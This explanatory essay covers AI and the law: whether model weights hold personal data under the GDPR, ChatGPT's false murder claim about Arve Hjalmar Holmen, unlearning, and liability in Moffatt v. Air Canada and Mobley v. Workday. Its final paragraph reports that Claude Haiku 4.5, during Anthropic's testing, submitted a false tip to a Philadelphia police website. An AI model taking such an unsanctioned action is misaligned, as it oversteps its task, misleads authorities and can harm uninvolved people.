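The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It covers any processing that is at least partly automated, but covers manual processing only if the data belong to a filing system, a structured set searchable by particular criteria. It exempts purely personal or household activities. A person's memory of a former colleague's divorce is neither automated nor part of a filing system, so the colleague cannot use the GDPR to demand its erasure.

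In 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled on notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took about people they met while preaching door to door. The notes served as a memory aid for later visits. The court held that data-protection law covered them if the preachers had arranged them so that they could easily look a person up again. The law would not have applied to a preacher who remembered the same conversations but wrote nothing down.

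The GDPR does not explain why it leaves out human memory, but some of the reasons for not treating a memory as a copy apply here too. People also cannot forget on request, and an inspector could check whether they had forgotten only by questioning them about their thoughts. Other rules, such as defamation law or a doctor's duty of confidence, apply once someone speaks.

A language model runs on computers, so using one is automated processing even if its training resembles human learning. A developer therefore cannot avoid the GDPR by arguing that its model merely remembers, as people do. It would have to argue instead that the weights contain no personal data.

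### The Hamburg authority's argument

The data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg, known by its initials HmbBfDI, made this argument in July 2024. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) reasons as follows:

1. The name in "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments has any information about her.
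2. Training records how tokens relate to each other. In some contexts "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would make "Mühe", the German for "effort". This is a fact about the German language and not about Mia Müller.
3. The model does not keep the sentence. An encrypted file has a key that restores the original in full, but no key turns a model's weights back into its training data.
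4. The EU court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each of them points to a particular person or to something that person owns. Tokens and the relations between them do not.
5. The weights therefore contain no personal data, and merely storing a model is not processing under the GDPR.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) notes that Denmark's authority also concluded in 2023 that a model is not itself personal data. The Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which is not considered personal data even if it was compiled from personal records.

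The argument from tokens would also imply that a typed medical record contains no information about the patient, because no single letter in it is about the patient. The information is in the arrangement of the letters. Similarly, if a model's weights make "gelogen" very probable after "Mia Müller hat", they contain information about her, even though no individual weight does. The missing key shows only that a model loses most of its training data. Llama 3.1 70B lost most of its data, yet it could still write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel.

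HmbBfDI's second argument does not depend on tokens. Under EU law, the test is whether someone could identify a person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. HmbBfDI says that models typically reproduce training data only under targeted attacks, which take expertise and may be illegal in Germany. An attacker also needs the original training data to tell a real extract from an invented one, and developers rarely publish it. In one well-known experiment, researchers spent only about $200 on queries, but HmbBfDI points out that this figure excludes their skill, their time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

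Researchers who want to prove where a text came from do need the training data, but a stalker who gets a correct home address from a chatbot can check it by going there. The claim about attacks is also harder to defend now that researchers have obtained most of a novel from two commercial models without bypassing any safeguards. But a private person's address appears in far fewer places than Harry Potter does, and for most people who appear only once or twice in the training data, HmbBfDI is probably right that the model keeps nothing anyone could recover.

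HmbBfDI concludes that the law controls what a model puts out but not what it "knows". This is similar to how the law treats a human mind, though HmbBfDI never makes that comparison. In its view, people can ask the organisation running a chatbot to correct or erase personal data in the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no rights over the model itself. The similarity is only partial, because the GDPR covers a company chatbot's answers but not gossip between friends.

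### The European Data Protection Board's test

Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, responded to a question from Ireland's authority about whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this is not always the case, and that authorities must look at each model.

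The Board considers that information may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Sag criticised the same verb as too vague in the New York copyright litigation, but the Board's test gives it some content. A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data the developer used, there is an insignificant probability that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model and an insignificant probability that somebody could obtain them through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

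Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. For other models, the developer has to produce evidence. Authorities may ask how it chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data, whether it used training methods that limit what a model retains about individuals, and how well the model resisted known attacks. If the documents do not support the claim of anonymity, the authority may find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The Board expects stricter tests for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use.

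| Question | Hamburg authority | European Data Protection Board |
|---|---|---|
| Do the weights contain personal data? | No | Sometimes, depending on the model |
| Can a person's rights reach the weights? | No, only inputs and outputs | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| Who has to show what the weights contain? | Nobody, since the answer never changes | The developer |
| Does unlawful training affect another company's use of the model? | No | It can, if personal data remain in the model |

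The Board wants a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer broke the law in training the model but then made it truly anonymous, the breach should not affect the model's later use.

The test treats a model quite differently from a person, mainly because of scale. Suppose that a model gives someone's correct address once in every 10,000 times that anyone asks. The chance that it comes out at least once in n attempts is

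1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Suppose a model reveals a piece of someone's personal information in 1 of every 10,000 requests, on average. A neighbour who asks ten times has about a 0.1 percent chance of getting it. If 10,000 people ask, or one person runs a program that asks 10,000 times, the chance that at least one request succeeds is about 63 percent. Few private people attract that many requests, but someone at the centre of an online scandal might. An acquaintance with the same information would get tired of the question long before being asked 10,000 times.

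### The man whom ChatGPT called a murderer

The hardest case for both views is information that was never true. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But the story correctly said that he had three sons and came from Trondheim, and the age gap it gave between two of the boys was close to the real one.

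OpenAI answered Holmen's own complaint with a standard reply. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. The group relied on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires an organisation to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the story, fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and restrict its use of his data during the investigation. It also suggested a fine.

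It isn't obvious what OpenAI should delete, because the model's training data probably contained no sentence accusing Holmen of murder. The model more likely built the story word by word from patterns in news reports about other people, so it behaved more like a witness who fills gaps with guesses than like someone with a bad memory. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, first considers whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. Their answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. ChatGPT gave Holmen's full name and home town and presented the crimes as fact, so his case looks fairly strong on that test. The EDPB also accepts that a model can produce inaccurate personal data because it infers them statistically.

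Under the Hamburg view, Holmen could still demand correction of the output. But HmbBfDI adds in a footnote that the accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself, so he would have no right to make OpenAI fine-tune it.

OpenAI later changed ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about a person, and the chatbot stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that false data may remain in the system. Ireland's authority took over the case in 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

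### Forgetting, filtering and retraining

People forget most of what they hear about each other without being asked, whereas a file of weights is unchanged ten years after the developer saves it. Commercial models go out of use quickly, but developers train the models that replace them on much of the same text.

The easiest substitute for making a model forget personal data is to filter its answers. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it. Blocking may be enough for a person who only wants to stop the model from repeating the data to others, but filters can block too much. In December 2024 Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment.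 The filter also kept ChatGPT from naming anyone else called Jonathan Turley.

Deleting a person's data and retraining the model from scratch is the most thorough method, and noyb argues that only this can make erasure certain. It is very expensive, and it might not help Holmen. If the story about him was never in the data, a retrained model could generate another false one.

Developers can reduce the retraining needed to delete a person's data by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' answers. To remove one person's record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 parts, that is 5 percent of the work. This helps less as requests accumulate. If 100 people ask for deletion and their records are scattered at random, the chance that any given part contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, so the developer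 would have to retrain almost all the models. The developer could handle requests in batches, but people would then wait longer.

Researchers are also working on "unlearning", which alters the weights of a finished model so that it loses particular information. The simplest version reverses the training step described earlier:

new weight = old weight + step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

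Applying this to a text about Holmen makes the model worse at predicting that text. The same weights also help produce everything else the model writes, so changing them too much damages its other abilities, while changing them too little may only hide the information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models kept 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. This rose to 83 percent after the weights were rounded to four bits each, a common way to save computer memory. Unlearning had changed many weights so little that they rounded to the same values as the original weights.

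People cannot erase a memory on request, but a developer that cannot delete personal data from a model has a weaker excuse, because it could have removed names and addresses before training. If it skipped that step, it is partly responsible for the difficulty.

### Court rulings and a proposed new definition

In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided *EDPS v. SRB*, which did not involve AI but affects the argument. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling them. The court held that a person's opinion is information about that person, but that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to find out who wrote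 the comments. The SRB itself could match codes to names, so its duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments.

By the same logic, a model's weights might be personal data for the developer, which holds the training data, but not for a hospital that downloads the model. This fits neither Hamburg's general rule nor a rule that every model contains personal data. For chatbots, the distinction between developer and hospital may matter less than it seems, because an answer that names Mia Müller and her street identifies her to any reader.

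Two months later the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. Regulators objected that this would narrow the concept considerably. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, and that negotiations on a final text must wait until the European Parliament settles its position.

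The governments' text would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. noyb says it would generally let companies rely on their own "legitimate interest" without asking for consent, even for data from old chats and social media posts, and calls this "digital expropriation". White describes the same provisions as clarifications with safeguards. People would keep their existing right to object. If the proposal becomes law, disputes will probably shift from whether a company could train on someone's data to what that person can demand afterwards.

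Authorities have done little enforcement so far. In 2024 Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final decision by a European authority about the period of ChatGPT's launch. The court had not yet published its reasons, so it was unclear whether it objected to the size of the fine or to the findings behind it. The article also credits pressure from regulators with real changes, such as the opt-out from training that OpenAI introduced after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023.

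On 17 November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority, the APD, published a decision about an app for making personalised chatbots. It allowed the company to train on ordinary conversations, partly because users could reasonably expect this. Training on sensitive information, such as a user's health or religion, required explicit consent, which the company did not have. The company has four months to comply or it must pay up to €2,000 a day. The decision limits what the model can be trained on but does not settle whether the conversations remain in the model. This is the practical approach if nobody can reliably remove them after training.

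### Carpenter and the nosy neighbour

The US Supreme Court considered a comparison between a company's records and a person's memory in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators suspected Timothy Carpenter of taking part in a series of robberies at Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores. They used a court order, which required less evidence than a search warrant, to obtain records of the phone masts his mobile had connected to. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, or about one every 14 minutes. They placed his phone near four of the robberies, and he was sentenced to more than 100 years in prison.

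Under the older cases, the police had done nothing wrong. In the 1970s the court ruled that the Fourth Amendment does not protect people's bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because anyone who reveals something to another party takes the risk that the other party will tell the government. The rule makes sense when the other party is a person. If you tell a friend about a crime, the friend may go to the police, and a detective who asks your neighbor when you left the house is not conducting a search.

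Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five of the nine justices, refused to put phone companies in the same position. He wrote that they are not typical witnesses because, unlike the nosy neighbour, they are always alert and their memory is "nearly infallible". Since the companies kept location records on everyone, the government could look back over as much as five years of a person's movements without having suspected that person in advance. The court held that obtaining seven days or more of these records is a search, for which the police generally need a warrant.

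Most of Carpenter's movements were visible to anybody on the street, and a neighbour could lawfully have reported any of those. The comparison between the phone company and a neighbour failed because the company recorded so many movements and kept the records for so long. Roberts's other reason was that people do not really choose to share their location, since a phone records it without any action by its owner beyond switching it on. But a customer does not choose to be seen by a neighbour either, so the quantity of data seems to have mattered most.

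Four justices dissented, for different reasons. Anthony Kennedy argued that the records belonged to the phone company, which had made them for its own business, and that Carpenter had no more right to them than to his bank's files. He thought bank and credit card records could reveal as much about a person's life, and that the majority had given police no way to tell which records now needed a warrant. He also pointed out that the data were imprecise, covering areas from about a dozen to several hundred city blocks. Samuel Alito objected that an order to hand over documents is different from officers searching a home. Clarence Thomas would have asked whose property the police had searched. Neil Gorsuch also disliked the older cases, but he asked why seven days should be the limit and said Carpenter should have argued that the records were partly his property.

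The dissenters were right that seven days is arbitrary, and the majority gave no principle for it. Still, *Carpenter* gives judges a number to start from, which Chhabria's theory of market dilution does not. An arbitrary threshold also seems better than treating four months of continuous records like a neighbour's chance look out of the window. Kennedy's comparison with bank records is harder to answer, so perhaps the court should have reconsidered the older cases as well, which is close to what Gorsuch wanted.

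Roberts's description only partly fits a language model. A model is always available and serves millions of people, but its memory is far from infallible, as Holmen found. When that many people can question a model, its false claims about a person can do more damage than accurate ones would. The phone company's records at least put Carpenter roughly where he had been.

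## Software compared to an employee: Moffatt v. Air Canada and Mobley v. Workday

Holmen complained about OpenAI because OpenAI built and ran the chatbot that called him a murderer. Many other firms buy AI from a supplier and use it to answer customers or sort job applications, work they used to pay people to do. The law already makes employers pay for mistakes made by those people. An airline passenger in Canada and a job applicant in the United States have brought cases that test how far a similar rule covers software.

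### Why employers pay for their employees' mistakes

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency is a summary of US case law that judges often follow. Under its section on vicarious liability, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. If a removal firm hires an experienced driver, trains him well and maintains its van, and he hits a cyclist while looking at his phone, the firm still owes the cyclist damages.

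The usual grounds of control, profit and ability to pay all apply here, because the firm can order the driver to put the phone away, earns money from his deliveries and can buy insurance. Harold Laski wrote in 1916 that a law that let masters be careless about their servants' wrongs would give up one of the most valuable checks on how people behave.

The rule applies only if the driver committed a tort, so if he crashed because of a heart attack that nobody could have predicted, the firm would normally owe nothing. He must also have been doing his job. If he had gone off on business of his own, which lawyers call a "frolic", the firm may escape liability.

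The driver is also liable, although cyclists mostly sue the firm because it can pay. He can be dismissed or prosecuted too, so both he and the firm have a reason to prevent accidents. When software does the work, only the firm has a reason to prevent harm.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page on the site, which gave the airline's actual policy of refusing the discount to customers who applied after travelling.

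Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the discount six days later and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon but no refund.

Moffatt took the claim, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean, in his words rather than the airline's, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission"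 and answered that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. (The prices listed in his decision actually give a difference of C$670.88. He made two slips of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour.)

Air Canada's argument would have failed for a human employee too. If a clerk at the check-in desk had given the same wrong answer, the airline could not have avoided liability by telling Moffatt to sue the clerk. The argument could work only if the chatbot were a legal person with its own money, and some legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI.

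But Rivers didn't treat the chatbot as an employee either, and this could matter in a closer case. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The carelessness had to be the airline's own, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page, but it did not explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

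Suppose a different airline had tested its chatbot on 10,000 questions, corrected every mistake and reviewed a sample of conversations each week. If the chatbot then misled one passenger, this airline could argue that it had taken reasonable care. But if a clerk had carelessly misled the passenger, the airline would be liable however carefully it had hired and trained the clerk. The passenger might therefore do better if the judge compared the chatbot to a clerk rather than to a web page.

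Sookman (2024) calls *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so courts don't have to follow it, and Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, received little argument from either side.

### Can a program be an agent?

The Restatement of Agency is an obstacle for a lawyer who wants to treat the chatbot as a clerk. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led its drafting, explains why in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. Agency is a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A program is not a person and cannot hold rights or owe duties, so it cannot be an agent, however independently it behaves. DeMott considers it an instrument, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

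Treating software as a tool takes away one of a company's excuses. DeMott points out that a malfunctioning program is not like an employee on a frolic, so a company cannot escape liability by saying that its software did something nobody had asked for. The drawback for the injured person is that vicarious liability does not apply, because it holds an employer responsible for an employee's tort and a tool cannot commit one. The victim has to show that the company itself was careless, or bring a product liability claim against whoever made the program.

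Contract law may help some customers. DeMott describes a case from 1917 in which Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for recitals that would show how closely its recordings matched live sound. The company had told its agent to promise payment only out of each recital's takings, but he hired the singers on the usual terms. The court held the company to those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect such an odd restriction. A passenger who reads a plausible refund policy on an airline's own website is in a similar position. A passenger whom a chatbot promised free flights for life would not be, because the customer's belief has to be reasonable.

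Software companies now call many of their products "agents", which makes the legal point easy to miss. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have thought hard about making an agent do what its user wants, but much less about loyalty or third parties who deal with the agent. Moffatt was a third party in this sense, a customer who dealt with Air Canada's chatbot.

Two replies to the Restatement try to keep the employer's liability without treating a program as a person. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) compares AI to a "judgment-proof" agent, someone with too little money to be worth suing. The victim can do little to guard against such an agent, while the person who uses it can prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use it. Lior therefore wants that person to pay, and gives the program no rights or duties.

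Lior needs only one consequence of agency, the employer's liability, and the reasons for it do not depend on the worker's consent, so the Restatement's definition is less of an obstacle than it first appears. But her proposal is stricter than the rule it borrows. Under the strict liability she argues for, the user of the AI would pay even if nobody had done anything wrong, whereas the removal firm does not pay for its driver's unforeseeable heart attack. It can also be hard to say who the employer is. When a chatbot misleads a passenger, the candidates include the airline, the company that sold it the chatbot and the developer of the underlying model.

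Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address a different gap in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer knew or intended, so a firm could escape them by replacing a person with a program, which has no intentions in the human sense. Ayres and Balkin would close the gap with objective standards, which judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of intent or knowledge. The people who design and use AI would have to take reasonable care to reduce the risks it creates, and using a machine would not reduce a company's duty.

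In a case like Moffatt's, a judge could adapt this test by asking whether a careful clerk would have given the chatbot's answer. If not, the company pays, even if it tested the chatbot thoroughly. Unlike Lior's rule, this test distinguishes the driver's heart attack from the driver's phone use. It is harder to apply where no human does the same job, such as ranking a million web pages in a second.

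California has barred the simplest version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, blame someone else or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That last argument could apply in many cases, because developers are often surprised by what their models do.

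### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He also says Hewlett Packard rejected him for a position whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there on contract.

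Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in 2023. US law forbids employers to discriminate by race, age or disability, and the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Judge Rita Lin, who at that stage had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true, let the case proceed on this theory. Her reasoning in the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) runs as follows:

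1. A company is an employer's agent under these statutes if the employer hands over to it something that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants.
2. Mobley plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had done so. On his account the software recommends some applicants and rejects others, instead of mechanically applying rules that the employer wrote.
3. Courts have always looked at which job the employer handed over, not at how the agent does it. It therefore makes no difference that Workday uses AI and not a person reading CVs in an office.
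4. Workday is itself liable if its screening discriminates.

DeMott's obstacle doesn't arise, because the agent is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages and that uses the software to do its work. Lin also treats agency differently from ordinary vicarious liability, because here it makes the contractor answer for its own conduct instead of making the employer answer for the worker.

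Lin's best example was a 1982 case about a company that ran a pension scheme for employers and used mortality tables that led to higher payments to men. The appeals court held that the company could be liable as the employers' agent, regardless of how it had calculated the payments. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have avoided liability by selling the employers a program that did the same calculation.

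Workday had a fair point about employees, because the federal appeals court for the western states had earlier refused to let workers sue individual supervisors under these statutes, even though supervisors are agents too. Lin looked at that court's reasons. The court had reasoned that Congress exempted small businesses to protect people with limited resources, and that an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct a supervisor who discriminates. Neither reason applies to Workday, which is a large company and, according to Mobley, not tightly controlled by its customers.

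She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know, so they would not have intentionally discriminated. If the vendor is not an agent, it seems that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin did not want to make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire, and neither does the email provider that carries the rejections. On this test, software is more like an employee than a tool when it takes part in the decision. Some software is harder to classify. One Workday feature compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The feature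 is close to a spreadsheet if a recruiter reads every application and glances at the label, but a recruiter with 2,000 applications who opens only the "strong" ones has left most of the decision to the label.

Workday's descriptions have moved between the two. Lin quoted its website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process". A spokesperson told HR Dive in 2026 that the tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else". Balkin expected this kind of opportunism when firms substitute software for people.

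Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because the complaint lacked evidence of intent. She also dismissed the claim that Workday is an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates and Mobley had found the jobs himself. That left his disparate impact claim, which concerns practices that put a protected group at a significant disadvantage, regardless of intent. Disparate impact is an objective standard of the sort Ayres and Balkin favour, and it suits software because no one has to prove that the software had a motive.

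### What the applicants still have to prove

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged forty and over so that they could join the age claim. She decided that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendations disadvantage older people. This was a preliminary step with a low standard of proof (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, N.D. Cal. 2025).

The answer to that question may also affect whether applicants can sue together, since copies of the same software can screen them all. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions about their pay and promotion. Lin quoted a passage from that decision accepting that applicants could sue together over a biased test that an employer gave to all of them. Each rejection needs its own inquiry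 if screening software is like a hiring manager, but one inquiry might be enough for everyone if it is like a test.

Workday speculated that the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites court filings that count about 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's software in the relevant period. That count presumably includes rejections a recruiter made by clicking a button in Workday, as well as automated ones. More than 15,000 people have joined the case so far.

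Workday has lost most of the legal arguments since then. HR Dive reports that Lin held that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. In June she also let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on whether its customers had broken the law. Lin rejected this because California's highest court holds such agents directly liable for what they do on an employer's behalf.

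The facts may be harder for the applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. For most of the 15,000, it says, there is no evidence that any AI feature scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contained no ages.

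Workday also says that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants get rejection or silence from most employers, so the comparison as described doesn't show whether older applicants got them more often where a feature was on. If older applicants did equally badly at both sets of employers, that would be strong evidence for Workday. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

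The case also shows how hard it is to question software. A lawyer can put a hiring manager under oath and ask why she rejected someone. The nearest equivalent for a program is to run thousands of CVs through it and compare the results. Workday says it does this, but according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a judge ruled in 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot see it.

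### Two hundred advisers and one chatbot

Vicarious liability assumes that employees make mistakes separately. That assumption fails when copies of the same software replace them, even if the software is exactly as reliable as they were.

Suppose that an airline employs 200 advisers who each take 500 calls about a new refund policy, 100,000 calls in all. Each adviser has an independent 1 percent chance of misreading the policy, and anyone who misreads it misleads all 500 callers. On average two advisers get it wrong, and 1,000 callers hear the wrong answer. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from the average, is

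500 × √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 704 callers.

Now suppose that one chatbot takes all the calls and also has a 1 percent chance of misreading the policy. On average it too misleads 1,000 callers, since 1 percent of 100,000 is 1,000. But it never misleads 1,000. It misleads either nobody or everybody, and the standard deviation is

100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9,950 callers.

| Who answers the calls | Average misled | Standard deviation | Chance that nobody is misled |
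|---|---|---|---|
| 200 advisers, each with a 1% chance of misreading the policy | 1,000 | 704 | 13% |
| One chatbot with a 1% chance of misreading the policy | 1,000 | 9,950 | 99% |
| One chatbot with a fresh 1% chance of error on every call | 1,000 | 31 | almost none |

In the last row, the chatbot has the policy right but sometimes words its answer wrongly at random, and it is then more predictable than the advisers. Real chatbots make both kinds of mistake. The dangerous kind comes from something every instance shares, such as the weights or the airline's instructions.

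If every misled customer could claim what Rivers awarded Moffatt, the average bill would be about C$651,000 with either the advisers or the chatbot. With the advisers, the chance that more than ten of them misread the policy, which would cost over C$3.3 million, is below one in 100,000. With the chatbot, there is a one in a hundred chance of a C$65 million bill. Employers are made liable partly because they can pay, and a small airline could pay the advisers' bill every year but might not survive one of C$65 million. This seems a good argument for requiring insurance, or for limiting how many customers a company exposes to an untested chatbot at once, but it is not an argument for excusing the company from liability.

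The comparison slightly favors the human advisers. They read the same training manual, so their mistakes are never fully independent. If the correlation between any two advisers' errors were 0.1, the standard deviation would rise from 704 to about 3,200. The airline can also fix every later call by correcting the chatbot once, whereas it would have to find and retrain mistaken advisers one by one. But someone has to notice the chatbot's mistake first, and when every instance makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to alert the airline, as there would be among human advisers.

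Buying models from several suppliers may not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but tend to make the same ones.

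For job applicants, shared errors could matter more than the average error rate. Suppose a recruiter wrongly rejects a qualified applicant 20 percent of the time. If ten employers' recruiters err independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten employers instead rely on a single model that has the same error rate and makes the same judgement each time, the chance is 20 percent, and sending more applications doesn't help. Lin made a related point when she wrote that Mobley's record was "even more compelling" because so many different employers had turned him down. He now has to prove that their software contributed to the rejections.

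### Strong on hard tasks and weak on easier ones

Employers usually assume that someone who is good at one task will be good at related ones, so nobody tests whether a person who has passed an accountancy exam can fill in an expenses form. In arguments about AI, the second meaning of "savant" is something with extraordinary skill and surprising weaknesses. People who use the word this way are warning against making the same assumption about a model.

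In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. None of the models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Such benchmarks include problems that most professionals could not solve. On Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

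Epoch's tasks were harder than stating a refund policy, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The test is better evidence that exam results predict performance at work poorly than that models fail at simple tasks. Still, the 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores suggests that a firm can learn little from a model's success at harder tasks about how well it will do the firm's own.

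This affects what counts as reasonable care. A firm that hires a qualified accountant and checks her references has usually done enough, but one that installs a chatbot because it scored well on difficult tests has not checked much. A judge could reasonably expect the firm to have tested the chatbot on its own refund policy. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so a firm would be unwise to use a second copy of the same model to check the chatbot.

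### An act with no employee to discipline

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Police marked it as spam. The incident was one of several that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). All of them happened while the company was testing Claude or using it internally.

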